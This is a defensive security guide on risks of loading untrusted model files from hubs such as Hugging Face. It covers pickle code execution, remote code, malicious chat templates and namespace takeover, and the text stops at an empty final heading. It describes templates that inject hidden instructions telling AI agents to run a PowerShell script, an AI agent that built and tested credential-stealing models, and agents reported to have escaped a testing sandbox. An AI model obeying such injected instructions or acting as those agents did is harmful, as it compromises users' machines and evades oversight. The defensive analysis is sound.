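# Guidelines for securing machine learning pipelines against untrusted model artifacts

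## What a model artifact contains and how loading it can run code

A trained machine learning model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that the training process sets. Training a large model is expensive, so researchers and engineers usually start from one that somebody else has trained and published on a model hub, a site where anyone can publish and download models. The largest hub, owned by the company Hugging Face, has over 2.1 million models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). Most people who download models from it have never met the publishers.

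Many downloaded models include files with instructions that a library carries out while opening them. *SECURITY.md*, the security policy of PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building models, states that "PyTorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one amounts to running untrusted code. Whoever made the file chose its instructions, so in the worst case loading it gives a stranger arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program they choose on the downloader's machine. Where this can happen depends on which model artifacts (files of any type that come with a model) the download includes.

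### From the hub to a running model

Users commonly load a language model from Hugging Face by installing Transformers, the company's Python library, and calling one function with the name of a repository, the folder that holds a model's files and their change history. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes the steps that follow. The library downloads the configuration and the weights. It uses the configuration to choose the model class, which is the Python code that defines the layers and their arithmetic. It builds an untrained model from that class, then loads the published weights into it. A second call loads the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.

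The table lists what can arrive on the way, mostly following the file descriptions in the documentation of Hugging Face.

| Part | Usual files | Contents | Data or program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in safetensors format | `model.safetensors`, often split into several files with an index | Arrays of numbers and a description of them | Data |
| Weights in pickle format | Names ending in `.bin`, `.pth` or `.ckpt` | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects, along with the numbers | Program |
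| Configuration | `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | Number of layers, size of the vocabulary, settings for generating text | Data from which the library selects and sets up code |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json`, `special_tokens_map.json` | Vocabulary, special tokens, maximum input length, name of the class to use | Mostly data |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja` | A script that turns a conversation into the text the model receives | Data that the library turns into a program |
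| Remote code | `modeling_*.py`, `tokenizer.py`, `hubconf.py` | Python source code | Program |
| Packages | Usually outside the repository | Libraries that the loading code imports | Program |

Weights in safetensors are only data and do nothing by themselves. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) points out that the array names are only conventions until some code interprets them, and that `config.json` does not fully define the computation either. Every model therefore needs code from somewhere, and whose code it is matters most for security. For a well-known architecture, the code is already in Transformers, which the user installed earlier and presumably trusts. For a new architecture, the code may come from the model's repository.

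*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains why publishers ship code with their models. Early neural networks used standard layers that a configuration file could describe. A developer who invents a new attention pattern or an unusual way of preparing the input has to include Python code with the weights, because the configuration has no standard name for it. For example, the repository for one DeepSeek model includes a Python file that defines the model's own configuration class. Loading the model can run that file, though in Transformers the user must first set `trust_remote_code=True`. Anyone who wants to try a new architecture soon after its release has a strong reason to do so.

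Remote code in turn imports packages written by other authors. Transformers can even use the hub to load optimized versions of the low-level routines that do arithmetic on a graphics processor, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

The chat template is stored as text but runs as a program. It is written in Jinja, a small language for filling in documents, which Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* compares to Python. The template loops over the messages in a conversation, tests conditions and can call two functions, one that raises an error and one that returns the current date and time. The library runs it whenever it formats a conversation, so the template keeps running long after the model has loaded. A user may not see it as a separate file. In GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, the template is a text value stored next to the weights. *Inference-Time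 Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that inference engines load it automatically and that changing it takes only ordinary file-editing tools.

Loading a configuration file can also run code. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish code-based formats, which store program objects directly, from data-based formats, which describe a model in a notation such as JSON, a plain text format for names and values. They also distinguish files that restore the complete model from those that restore only the weights. A file that restores the complete model has to represent the model's behaviour, which is difficult for data-based formats. Keras, another framework, stores the architecture as JSON but allows a layer that wraps any Python expression, and the saved file may then contain that expression as compiled Python. A "safe mode", on by default, refuses to load such layers. Digregorio and colleagues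 tested methods that restore complete models and advertise security, including Keras's safe mode, and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which allowed arbitrary code execution. Judging whether a JSON file is safe to load therefore requires knowing what the loading library does with it.

### How a pickle file runs

Pickle is Python's general storage format. PyTorch has traditionally used it for weights, and it remains common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only in pickle format.

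A PyTorch file is only partly pickle. According to the PyTorch documentation, saving a model has produced a ZIP archive since version 1.6.0. One folder in the archive holds the numbers as raw bytes, which are as inert as the numbers in any other format. A small separate file, `data.pkl`, is the pickle program that specifies how to assemble those numbers into Python objects.

Loading a pickle file is a case of deserialization, which means rebuilding a program's objects from stored bytes. In comments in the source of the `pickletools` module (Android's code archive keeps a copy), Python's developers describe a pickle as a program for a virtual machine, here a small interpreter inside Python. The machine keeps objects on a stack, where instructions add and remove them, and in a memo, a numbered list of objects that later instructions may need again. It carries out each instruction once, from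 first to last, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic. At the instruction STOP, it returns the object on top of the stack as the loaded object.

Most instructions do routine work, such as putting a number on the stack or gathering the top few objects into a list, but a few are dangerous. GLOBAL (in newer files also STACK_GLOBAL) reads the names of a module and a function or class inside it, imports the module and puts the function or class on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function with them and puts the result back.

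The documentation for Python's *pickle* module includes a harmless example, a 35-byte file that prints "hello world" when Python loads it.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports Python's operating-system module and fetches a function that runs a command | The function |
| MARK | Puts down a marker | The function, the marker |
| STRING | Adds the text of a command that prints "hello world" | The function, the marker, the text |
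| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one set of arguments | The function, the arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls the function; the words appear on the screen | The number 0, which the function returned |
| STOP | Returns the top object | Empty |

A user who loads this file gets the number 0 instead of a model, and would notice. But a file can also make the call and then return the expected data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a version that prints a sentence and then returns the original data intact. If it had run something silent instead of printing, the load would have looked normal, so a working model is no evidence that its file was harmless.

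Pickle's limits on what a file can do provide very little protection. Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so a file can call only what is already on the victim's machine. But Python has built-in functions that run any text as Python code, and a pickle file can carry text. Pickle also lacks loops and conditions, but the function that REDUCE calls is ordinary Python and can do anything Python can. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article on model files by the security company Trail of Bits, adds that importing a module runs code in that module, so GLOBAL is risky even where no REDUCE follows. Another instruction, BUILD, can change an object that the file has already made. Kellas and colleagues therefore count a delayed attack as part of the threat. In this attack, the load does nothing suspicious, but the file replaces one of the model's own functions, and the attacker's code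 runs when the user calls it.

The pickle format can call functions because many objects are more than a list of values. Python's documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. An open file cannot be saved to disk, so the object saves the file's name and the line number, and loading reopens the file and reads forward to that line. A class that needs special handling can define a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. The saving program writes both into the pickle, and the loading program makes the call. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a class for arrays of weights whose `__reduce__` method names a function that reads the numbers from a file. Storing a class by name also has the benefit that when a developer fixes a bug in it, objects saved years before get the fixed version on loading.

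A harmless model and a malicious one may contain the same instructions but name different functions. Scanners check which functions a file names before anyone loads it, and restricted loaders permit only functions on an approved list.

Python's developers did once try to build a check into pickle itself. Up to version 2.2 the loader tested whether a function carried a mark that declared it safe to call. They took the tests out in version 2.3 and gave up what the comments in Android's copy call "any pretense" of safety with untrusted files, on the grounds that nobody had done an adequate security analysis and no use justified the cost of one. The documentation now opens with a warning to load only data that one trusts. (It also has a trap for the curious. The command `python -m pickle` displays a file's contents by loading it, while `python -m pickletools` lists the instructions without carrying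 them out. Only the second is suitable for a stranger's file.)

### What an attacker can do, and what a research machine offers

Defenders should plan for an attacker who can publish a model artifact or alter one that other people already use, for instance by taking over the publisher's account. This attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine, so the attack works only if the victim chooses to download and load the model.

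Kellas and colleagues use a narrow version of this threat model, in which the user opens a pickle-based model through a library they trust and the attacker controls only the pickle program. Digregorio and colleagues consider malicious model artifacts more broadly, but the attacker's goal is still arbitrary code execution. The broader version fits practice better, because a user who loads a new model often loads its configuration, template and Python files at the same time. Neither version covers an attacker who tampers with the weights so that the model gives bad answers. That danger is real, but it calls for different defences because such a model can be stored in a safe file and never run the attacker's code.

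Code that runs during a load normally has the permissions of the user who started it, and on a research machine these tend to be broad. The machine usually stores a hub token, a secret that the user's scripts use to log in to the hub. If the token allows writing, an attacker can publish altered models under the user's name and reach everyone who trusts that name. The machine may also hold a saved login to a shared cluster and cloud keys, which an attacker can use to access storage and run up large computing bills. Unpublished data, code and weights are often in the same home directory.

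Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TCHST 301*, a security vendor's page on this kind of attack, gives a similar list: stolen GitHub and cloud credentials, theft of data and models, and in the worst case control of the whole cloud account. It also mentions that an attacker could use the stolen credentials to overwrite other models in the organization's storage, which would expose colleagues who never used the original file. A vendor's list of possibilities isn't evidence of how often they happen, but Kellas and colleagues cite earlier research that found malicious models on Hugging Face containing code to steal credentials and give an attacker remote control of the machine. Trail of Bits demonstrated an altered PyTorch model that, when loaded, listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. The company also worried that if a cloud service runs models supplied by customers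 and separates their jobs poorly, one customer's malicious file could steal another's models.

### Likelihood and reach

Exposure from loading a model combines how likely attacker-controlled code is to run with what that code could reach if it did. Someone who uses an empty virtual machine with no credentials or network access to open a model from an unknown account accepts a fairly high likelihood of running such code, but the code could reach very little. Someone who opens a famous laboratory's model on a laptop logged in to all their accounts is less likely to run attacker-controlled code, but that code could reach far more, so the second person is not obviously safer.

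The chance of a compromise grows with the number of models loaded. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100,000 runs hostile code and that a research group loads 2,000 models in a year. The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^2000, or about 2%. Choosing publishers more carefully might halve that chance. Loading every model on machines without credentials would leave it at about 2% but greatly reduce what the group could lose.

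Most practices for handling models reduce either the likelihood that malicious code runs or the reach of that code if it does. Checking the publisher, choosing a format that holds only numbers, scanning the files and refusing remote code all lower the likelihood. Sandboxing limits the reach by restricting the files, credentials, devices and network addresses that a program can use. Keeping cloud keys off the machine that loads the model also limits the reach. Palo Alto Networks' page recommends trusted sources, vetting and safer formats, which lower the likelihood, alongside sandboxing, which limits the reach, without distinguishing between the two kinds of protection.

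It helps to distinguish scanning from sandboxing because they fail differently. When a scanner misses a malicious file, the user is as badly off as with no scanner, and perhaps worse off because they feel safe. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that they trusted security-oriented settings more than was justified, given the flaws in those settings. A sandbox can limit what a malicious file can reach even if nobody recognized the file as malicious, but it can't block all access because the work requires some. A job that adapts a downloaded model to unpublished data has to read that data, but it can usually run without the user's cloud keys and, once the files are on the disk, often without the network.

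## What attackers have put on model hubs, and how often

The attacks that researchers have documented on Hugging Face differ in how much the victim had to do. A malicious pickle file runs as soon as an unprotected program loads it. The best-known attacks of 2026 instead required the user to run a script by hand, allow remote code or paste a command that the model had printed. Storing the weights in a safer format would have stopped only some of these attacks.

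### Pickle files

The first attacks used pickle files. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, by the software security company JFrog, presented one such model as a reminder that the hub was not immune despite its own scanning. According to HITB (2024), which reposted an Ars Technica article, JFrog's investigation found roughly 100 models that did something hidden and unwanted when a user loaded them. JFrog called 10 of them "truly malicious". Most of the others appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. The most worrying model opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

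In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two more models that opened reverse shells. Judging by screenshots of the repositories, the models had been on the hub for over eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). They probably did little harm, because PyTorch's ordinary loading function could not open them and they did not imitate any popular model. The engineer who found them thought they looked like a test of a new technique.

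Such files still turn up. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10.2 KB pickle file with no weights. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it when the researcher found it. Checking the file size would have exposed it, since even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes. In May 2026 the same researcher reported another malicious model in *Malicious ML Model Report*, this time after running it and monitoring its behaviour.

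### A script that users ran by hand

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a repository near the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The attacker had copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had added instructions to download the whole repository and start a script.

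The script first printed fake training output to pass for an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. After several more downloads, the victim's machine was running an infostealer, a program that stole browser passwords and login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts and keys for remote logins, and sent them to the attacker. The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS, the script failed without any message.

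The command came from another site, so the attacker could change what victims received without touching the repository, and pinning the repository to one revision would not have helped. Reading the script might have helped, because a legitimate loader has no reason to fetch a command from a text-sharing site and run it. The attack did not depend on the format of the weights.

The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, and The Hacker News (2026) reports the same suspicion. The evidence is good for the likes, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names built on one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer offers no similar breakdown of the downloads, so their inflation is only a plausible inference. It also doesn't say how many machines were infected. Even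 a genuine download infected a machine only if the user then ran the script on Windows.

HiddenLayer then found six more repositories under another account, with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Several had names based on well-known model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The account had uploaded all six on 24 April, so the campaign was about two weeks old when HiddenLayer noticed it. One of the campaign's servers had also hosted malware connected with a counterfeit JavaScript package, which suggests that the attackers were targeting open-source software generally, with models as one channel among several.

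### Models that an AI agent built

On 24 November 2026, a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which contained a credential stealer instead of model weights. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent was ARTEX, an offensive security tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's report.

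The agent had given its code three ways to run: as remote code, which the user had to allow; from two pickle files; and through a chat template that tried to break out of the restricted environment in which Transformers processes templates. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, and Transformers blocks the template, so the main danger for someone with current software was remote code. Servers that process templates without restrictions were also vulnerable to the template.

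Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran in a test on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets, including its OpenAI key and a database password, to a repository on Hugging Face. It would have done the same with any victim's secrets. A firewall that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would not have stopped the theft unless it also blocked uploads.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It had no weights and searched for settings that seem to belong to one model-serving platform. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Between the two models, the account had uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe how a tokenizer loads. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

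JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Its evidence is stronger than most reports can offer, because any stolen data would have arrived in repositories that JFrog could examine, and those were empty. It is less clear whether the episode should be called a crime. The agent was also running a phishing server, which suggests this was not harmless research, but nobody has identified the person who directed it.

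### Chat templates that lead to a command

A scan two days later covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün carried it out for malspark, an open-source security project. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts. All five contained language models in GGUF format and advertised "uncensored" models or similar variants.

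The account Mir2k had published two of them. Each model file had a Windows program attached after the weights, where the usual software for running GGUF models never reads. The program was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the machine. It could steal browser passwords, record the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. The attacker used the chat template to make the model begin every answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Loading the model did not start the trojan, but copying and running that line extracted it from the model file and started it.

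Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then added the harmful instruction on 26 November. Anyone who downloaded a model before then got the trojan without the line that starts it. A reviewer who checked the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong with it, but could have received the altered version later if they had not pinned the revision.

The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, held identical copies of one small model and targeted AI agents. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run PowerShell commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

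By 27 November the five repositories had 2,428 downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) lists 1,488 and 458 for the two Mir2k models and a total of 482 for the three from timdedid. Düzgün's headline calls these downloads "victims", although the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) criticizes the headline and adds that nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected. The number of infected machines must be well below 2,428, because the early downloads had no trigger and a user or agent still had to take further steps.

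The count kept rising until Hugging Face disabled the repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives a later total of 2,807. The takedown did not remove copies hosted elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of timdedid's models, with 173 downloads, still available from Ollama, a tool and library for running models locally. Its digest matched that of the malicious file.

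Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that templates could carry hidden instructions, well before Düzgün found the method in real attacks.

### The hub as a lure and a warehouse

Attackers also use Hugging Face in ways that involve no model. In late November 2026, JFrog found at least 3,501 Spaces (small applications hosted on the hub) and 201 model repositories that advertised tools such as game cheats. Some of the model repositories were empty. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes how these pages led visitors through GitHub to a fake download page with instructions to paste a command that installed an infostealer.

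In another campaign, criminals stored an Android trojan on the hub because phones and security products tend to trust traffic from a well-known site. The security company Bitdefender counted more than 6,000 changes to the repository in about 29 days, as the attackers kept replacing the file with new variants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* reports that the campaign appears to have infected thousands of people. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) reports that the operator of a malicious JavaScript package also used the hub for storage and kept stolen data in private datasets there. These cases are abuse of the hub, but they are little evidence of how risky it is to load a model, and a count of every malicious repository would mix them with cases where loading the model is the danger.

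In July 2026 an attacker used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's own internal systems, running code through a dataset loader and a configuration template, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. The company found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models. SC Media UK attributed the intrusion to OpenAI agents in an article titled *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*.

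### How common malicious models are

Five malicious repositories in 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million. Other reported rates are far higher. MalHug, a research system for detecting malicious code on model hubs, found 91 malicious models among roughly 705,000 in 2024. *Canary*, an audit of chat templates, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models. Protect AI, which scans models on Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that its scans of about 1.41 million repositories had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

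| Count | What counted as a hit | Hits | Searched | Hits per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, all repositories | An attack through a template or data hidden after the weights | 5 repositories | 3,273,389 repositories | 1.5 |
| Düzgün, GGUF repositories only | The same | 5 repositories | 226,310 repositories | 22 |
| *Canary* | A template that covertly changes the model's behaviour | 24 templates | 185,000 models | 130 |
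| MalHug | Malicious code in a model | 91 models | About 705,000 models | 130 |
| Protect AI | At least one unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 models | About 1.41 million repositories | 37,000 |

The highest rate is more than 20,000 times the lowest. (The match between *Canary* and MalHug is a coincidence, because they looked for different things.)

Much of the gap comes from treating a flag as an attack. Protect AI's total averages nearly seven issues per flagged model, and an issue means only that a file contains something that could be dangerous. Harmless pickle files and test samples can also trigger such a warning. nono31's repository *malicious-models-repo* has six files marked unsafe, with names that describe their contents, such as `malicious_pickle.pkl`. People misjudge these files too. In a discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a 44-byte GGUF file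 as suspicious. Someone in the thread wrote "My mistake" after a reply explained that the file was a labelled demonstration of a bug.

JFrog's early investigation gives a rough idea of how much such demonstrations matter. It found roughly 100 models that took hidden actions, a stricter test than a scanner's warning, but only about one in ten was truly malicious. JFrog counted a model as malicious when it did real damage to the user's security, for example by opening a reverse shell to an outside address. A researcher can prove a point by having the model open a calculator or print a message, but the file doesn't always show whether its maker was a researcher or a criminal. JFrog's rule is sensible for a defender because anyone who loads a harmful file is exposed whatever its maker intended.

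The counts also cover different kinds of attack. Düzgün looked for poisoned templates and for data hidden after the weights. Neither sign would reveal a malicious pickle file or Python script, so the rate of 1.5 per million can't serve as an estimate for malicious models of every kind. The scan certainly covered the 226,310 repositories that, according to Faisal, held GGUF models, but what it tested in the other three million is less certain. ThreatRoundup reports that the scan read 572,184 chat templates, which suggests that it included templates from other formats, although a GGUF repository often holds several model files with a template in each. For the attacks that the scan was designed to find, 22 per million is the fairer figure.

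*Canary* used a broader definition than Düzgün, counting templates that insert hidden instructions, suppress content or react to what the user typed, whether or not they lead to malware. A tool that examines only model formats would have missed the fake Privacy Filter, because its harmful part was an ordinary script that the user was meant to run.

A census also misses repositories that were removed before the scan. Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories two days before Düzgün's scan and had removed the fake Privacy Filter in May. The number of malicious repositories online at once is roughly the number that arrive per day multiplied by the days each one survives. Five at once would therefore mean about 260 a year if they typically last a week, but only seven or eight a year if they last eight months, as the two from 2025 apparently did. The recent cases mostly lasted days,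 so the yearly number is probably much larger than a census count.

A reasonable working figure for models that would really attack their user is tens per million repositories at any one time, though it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It lies between Düzgün's count and MalHug's. If only a tenth of MalHug's 91 models were truly malicious, as in JFrog's sample, MalHug's rate would drop to 13 per million. Protect AI's total helps a team judge how many warnings it will have to deal with, but is not an estimate of attacks.

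A group that picked 2,000 repositories at random would have a 0.3% chance of getting at least one malicious model if the rate were 1.5 per million, and a 23% chance if it were 130 per million. In practice, most people load models from a small number of well-known publishers, where the risk is probably much lower than average. The attackers concentrated on new releases, famous names and "uncensored" variants from unfamiliar accounts, so people who look for those face a higher risk than any average shows.

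There are fewer confirmed victims than downloads or flags. HiddenLayer counted none for the fake Privacy Filter, JFrog found none for the AI agent's models, and the number for the GGUF models is unknown. This is only weakly reassuring, because a user whose passwords leak has little reason to suspect a model. Still, high download totals are not evidence of many infections. The table below lists the main cases by route.

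| Route and case | Reach | What the victim had to do | How it came to light | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file: models in JFrog's report, early 2024 | About 100 models, 10 truly malicious | Load the model | JFrog's investigation | Unknown |
| Pickle file: two models, February 2025 | Over eight months online | Open the file by unusual means | ReversingLabs' research | Unknown |
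| Pickle file: false Qwen2 model, March 2026 | 108 downloads | Load the model | An independent researcher | Unknown |
| Script in the repository: fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | About 244,000 downloads, probably inflated | Run the script on Windows | HiddenLayer's research | No count |
| Remote code, with pickle and template as alternatives: AI agent's models, November 2026 | 13 repositories, including tests | Allow remote code, or use old or unrestricted software | JFrog's research | None found |
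| Chat template and hidden program: Mir2k, November 2026 | 1,946 downloads by 27 November | Run a command that the model printed | Düzgün's scan | Unknown |
| Chat template aimed at agents: timdedid, November 2026 | 482 downloads by 27 November | Let an agent run PowerShell commands | Düzgün's scan | Unknown |
| Hub as a lure: fake game cheats, November 2026 | At least 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories | Paste a command from an outside page, or open a downloaded archive | JFrog's research | Unknown |
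| Hub as storage: Android trojan | Over 6,000 changes in about 29 days | Install a fake security app and its "update" | Bitdefender's research | Apparently thousands |
| Malicious dataset: intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Some internal datasets and credentials | Process the dataset | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Hugging Face |

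## Checking who published a model and fixing the exact version

Models from well-known publishers are safer than models from strangers, but only if the files come from those publishers. A model hub lets anyone register an unclaimed account name and copy somebody else's description, so users have to check who the publisher is. They also have to make sure the files they load later are the ones they checked.

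### Finding the maker's account

The safest way to find a model's repository is to follow the link from the maker's own website, where only the maker can add links, or from the paper that introduced the model. The user can then compare the account name, letter by letter, with the one in their code. Starting from the hub's search page or trending list is riskier, as the fake Privacy Filter showed. A link from a model's description to a company's website doesn't prove that the company published the model, because anybody can add one.

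A familiar account name is weak evidence of who published a model, because hubs give each name to whoever registers it first. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a security study of applications on model hubs, examined 8,462 organizations with applications on Hugging Face and found that about half (4,329) had the same name as an organization on GitHub. Because names are this predictable, an attacker can find organizations that are active on GitHub but absent from Hugging Face and register their names before they do.

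Downloads, likes and trending rank measure attention, which attackers can fake. No one seems to have measured how often publishers do this. Even genuine counts reflect only past activity, so if an attacker takes over a popular account, the altered model inherits its downloads and likes, along with any verified badge. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, include this case in their threat model and expect users to be more willing to allow remote code from an account that looks trustworthy.

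A badge can at best connect an account to an organization, and it does not show that anyone has inspected the files. A missing badge also means little. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counted organization verification among the Hugging Face defences that were incomplete or not widely adopted. A green check mark in the model catalogue of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for machine learning, means that Google has verified that the model can run there, and has nothing to do with the publisher. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that Vertex AI still listed some models as verified after their publishers had deleted their accounts.

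### When a familiar name changes owner

Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks studied what happens to abandoned account names on Hugging Face. A model's address there consists of an account name and a model name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. When an organization deletes its account, the account name becomes available. A stranger can register it, create a model with the old name and upload different files. Every program that still loads the old address then downloads the stranger's files.

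The danger is easiest to miss when the original owner has moved the model. Suppose a company buys another, transfers the acquired company's models to a new account and later deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same programs load the attacker's model without interruption. If the owner deletes the account without moving the models, the old address returns an error until somebody claims it, which gives users a chance to notice.

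Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Vertex AI and on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which also offers models from Hugging Face. In both catalogues they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service they registered one of these account names, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and had the service deploy it. On Vertex AI this got them into a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure they obtained the permissions of the machine that served the model, which an attacker could use as a foothold in a customer's environment. They removed the backdoors afterwards.

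They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models with reclaimable names, some of them well known. They give no exact number and describe no attack by a criminal, so there is good evidence that the method works but little about how often anyone uses it.

Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for orphaned models and blocked their deployment. This protects Google's customers but not people who download from Hugging Face directly. *Your Space is My Zone*, which uses data from 2025, still reports that deleted account names on Hugging Face can be reused, and recommends that hubs restrict the reuse of important names, as GitHub does. Hugging Face may have tightened its rules since then, but a user should not rely on that.

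The same study found a related fault in Spaces. Hugging Face built each application's web address by joining the account name and the application name with a hyphen, so different pairs of names could produce the same address. Of 152 outside websites that embedded Spaces applications, nine pointed to a deleted application whose address an attacker could claim.

A team can check its own projects for the problem by listing every model address in its code, including those in default settings, comments and example notebooks, and requesting each one. Any address that returns an error or redirects to a different account needs correcting. If a stranger has already taken the name, the request will produce neither sign, but the repository's history may reveal the takeover, for instance if it begins after the team first used the model.

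### Pinning a model, with an example

Pinning means accepting only one exact revision or file, which protects against most changes after the first download. Hugging Face repositories use Git to track changes to files. Each saved change is a commit, with a 40-character identifier that Git computes from the files and their history. A branch, usually `main`, is a movable label that points to the latest commit in a line of work.

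Suppose a team wants to load a model called `example-lab/translator`. It could ask for it in any of these ways:

```python
# By name alone
AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/translator")

# By branch
AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/translator", revision="main")

# By full commit identifier
AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/translator",
    revision="3f9c1e7a5b2d4806c9e1f7a3b5d2084c6e9f1a7b")
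```

The team checks the model on Monday. On Wednesday an attacker steals the publisher's hub token and uploads an altered file to `main`. On Thursday the first two commands load the attacker's file, because a name without a revision refers to the latest state of the main branch, while the third command still loads the files the team checked.

If the publisher deletes the account and a stranger registers the name, the commit identifier still protects the team. The stranger's repository will normally have no commit with that identifier, so the load fails. If the stranger has uploaded a copy of the old history, the load retrieves the old files.

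A commit identifier specifies which revision the hub should send, but the team may still depend on the hub to send the right files. Checking a digest removes that dependence. The team downloads the files, computes a digest of each with a standard function such as SHA-256 (on Linux, `sha256sum model.safetensors`), and loads the model from the local folder only if the digests match recorded values. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes such a check for systems that serve models to users, on the assumption that an attacker may control the storage site or the network. A model usually consists of several files, so the check has to cover all of them.

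| Request | Attacker alters the repository | Stranger takes over the account name | Hub or network delivers altered files | First download was already malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Branch | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Full commit identifier | Loads the old files | Fails, or loads the old files | Protects only if the downloading program checks the files | No protection |
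| Digest of every file | Refuses the altered files | Refuses the stranger's files | Refuses the altered files | No protection |

Digests also work where commit identifiers do not, such as on a copy from another hub or a colleague's disk, and they can reveal changes to files already on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues warn that an attacker could replace a model in the local cache, where libraries keep downloaded files, so that later loads run the attacker's code even though the original repository is clean. Checking the digest before each load would catch this, as long as no other program can alter the files between the check and the load.

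The main limit of pinning, shown in the last column of the table, is that a team whose first download was malicious will keep getting the same malicious files. Pinning an early revision of a Mir2k model, for example, would have kept the trojan. If the team copies a digest from the page that offers the file, an attacker who controls the page can change both, so a digest on the maker's own website is better evidence.

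Pinning also blocks fixes, so someone has to decide when to move to a newer revision and check the new files before changing the pin. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends recording the exact version with the results of each run and updating it through a controlled process. The reason is mostly reproducibility, since a model behind a movable name can change its behaviour without notice even when no attack is involved.

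Few projects fix the exact version of the models they use. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source applications that used models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub. Only 47 (12%) specified a model version. That count includes version tags, which a maintainer can move to a different commit, so fewer than 12% may have fixed the exact version. The code dates from February 2024, and practice may have improved since.

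### How long hashing takes

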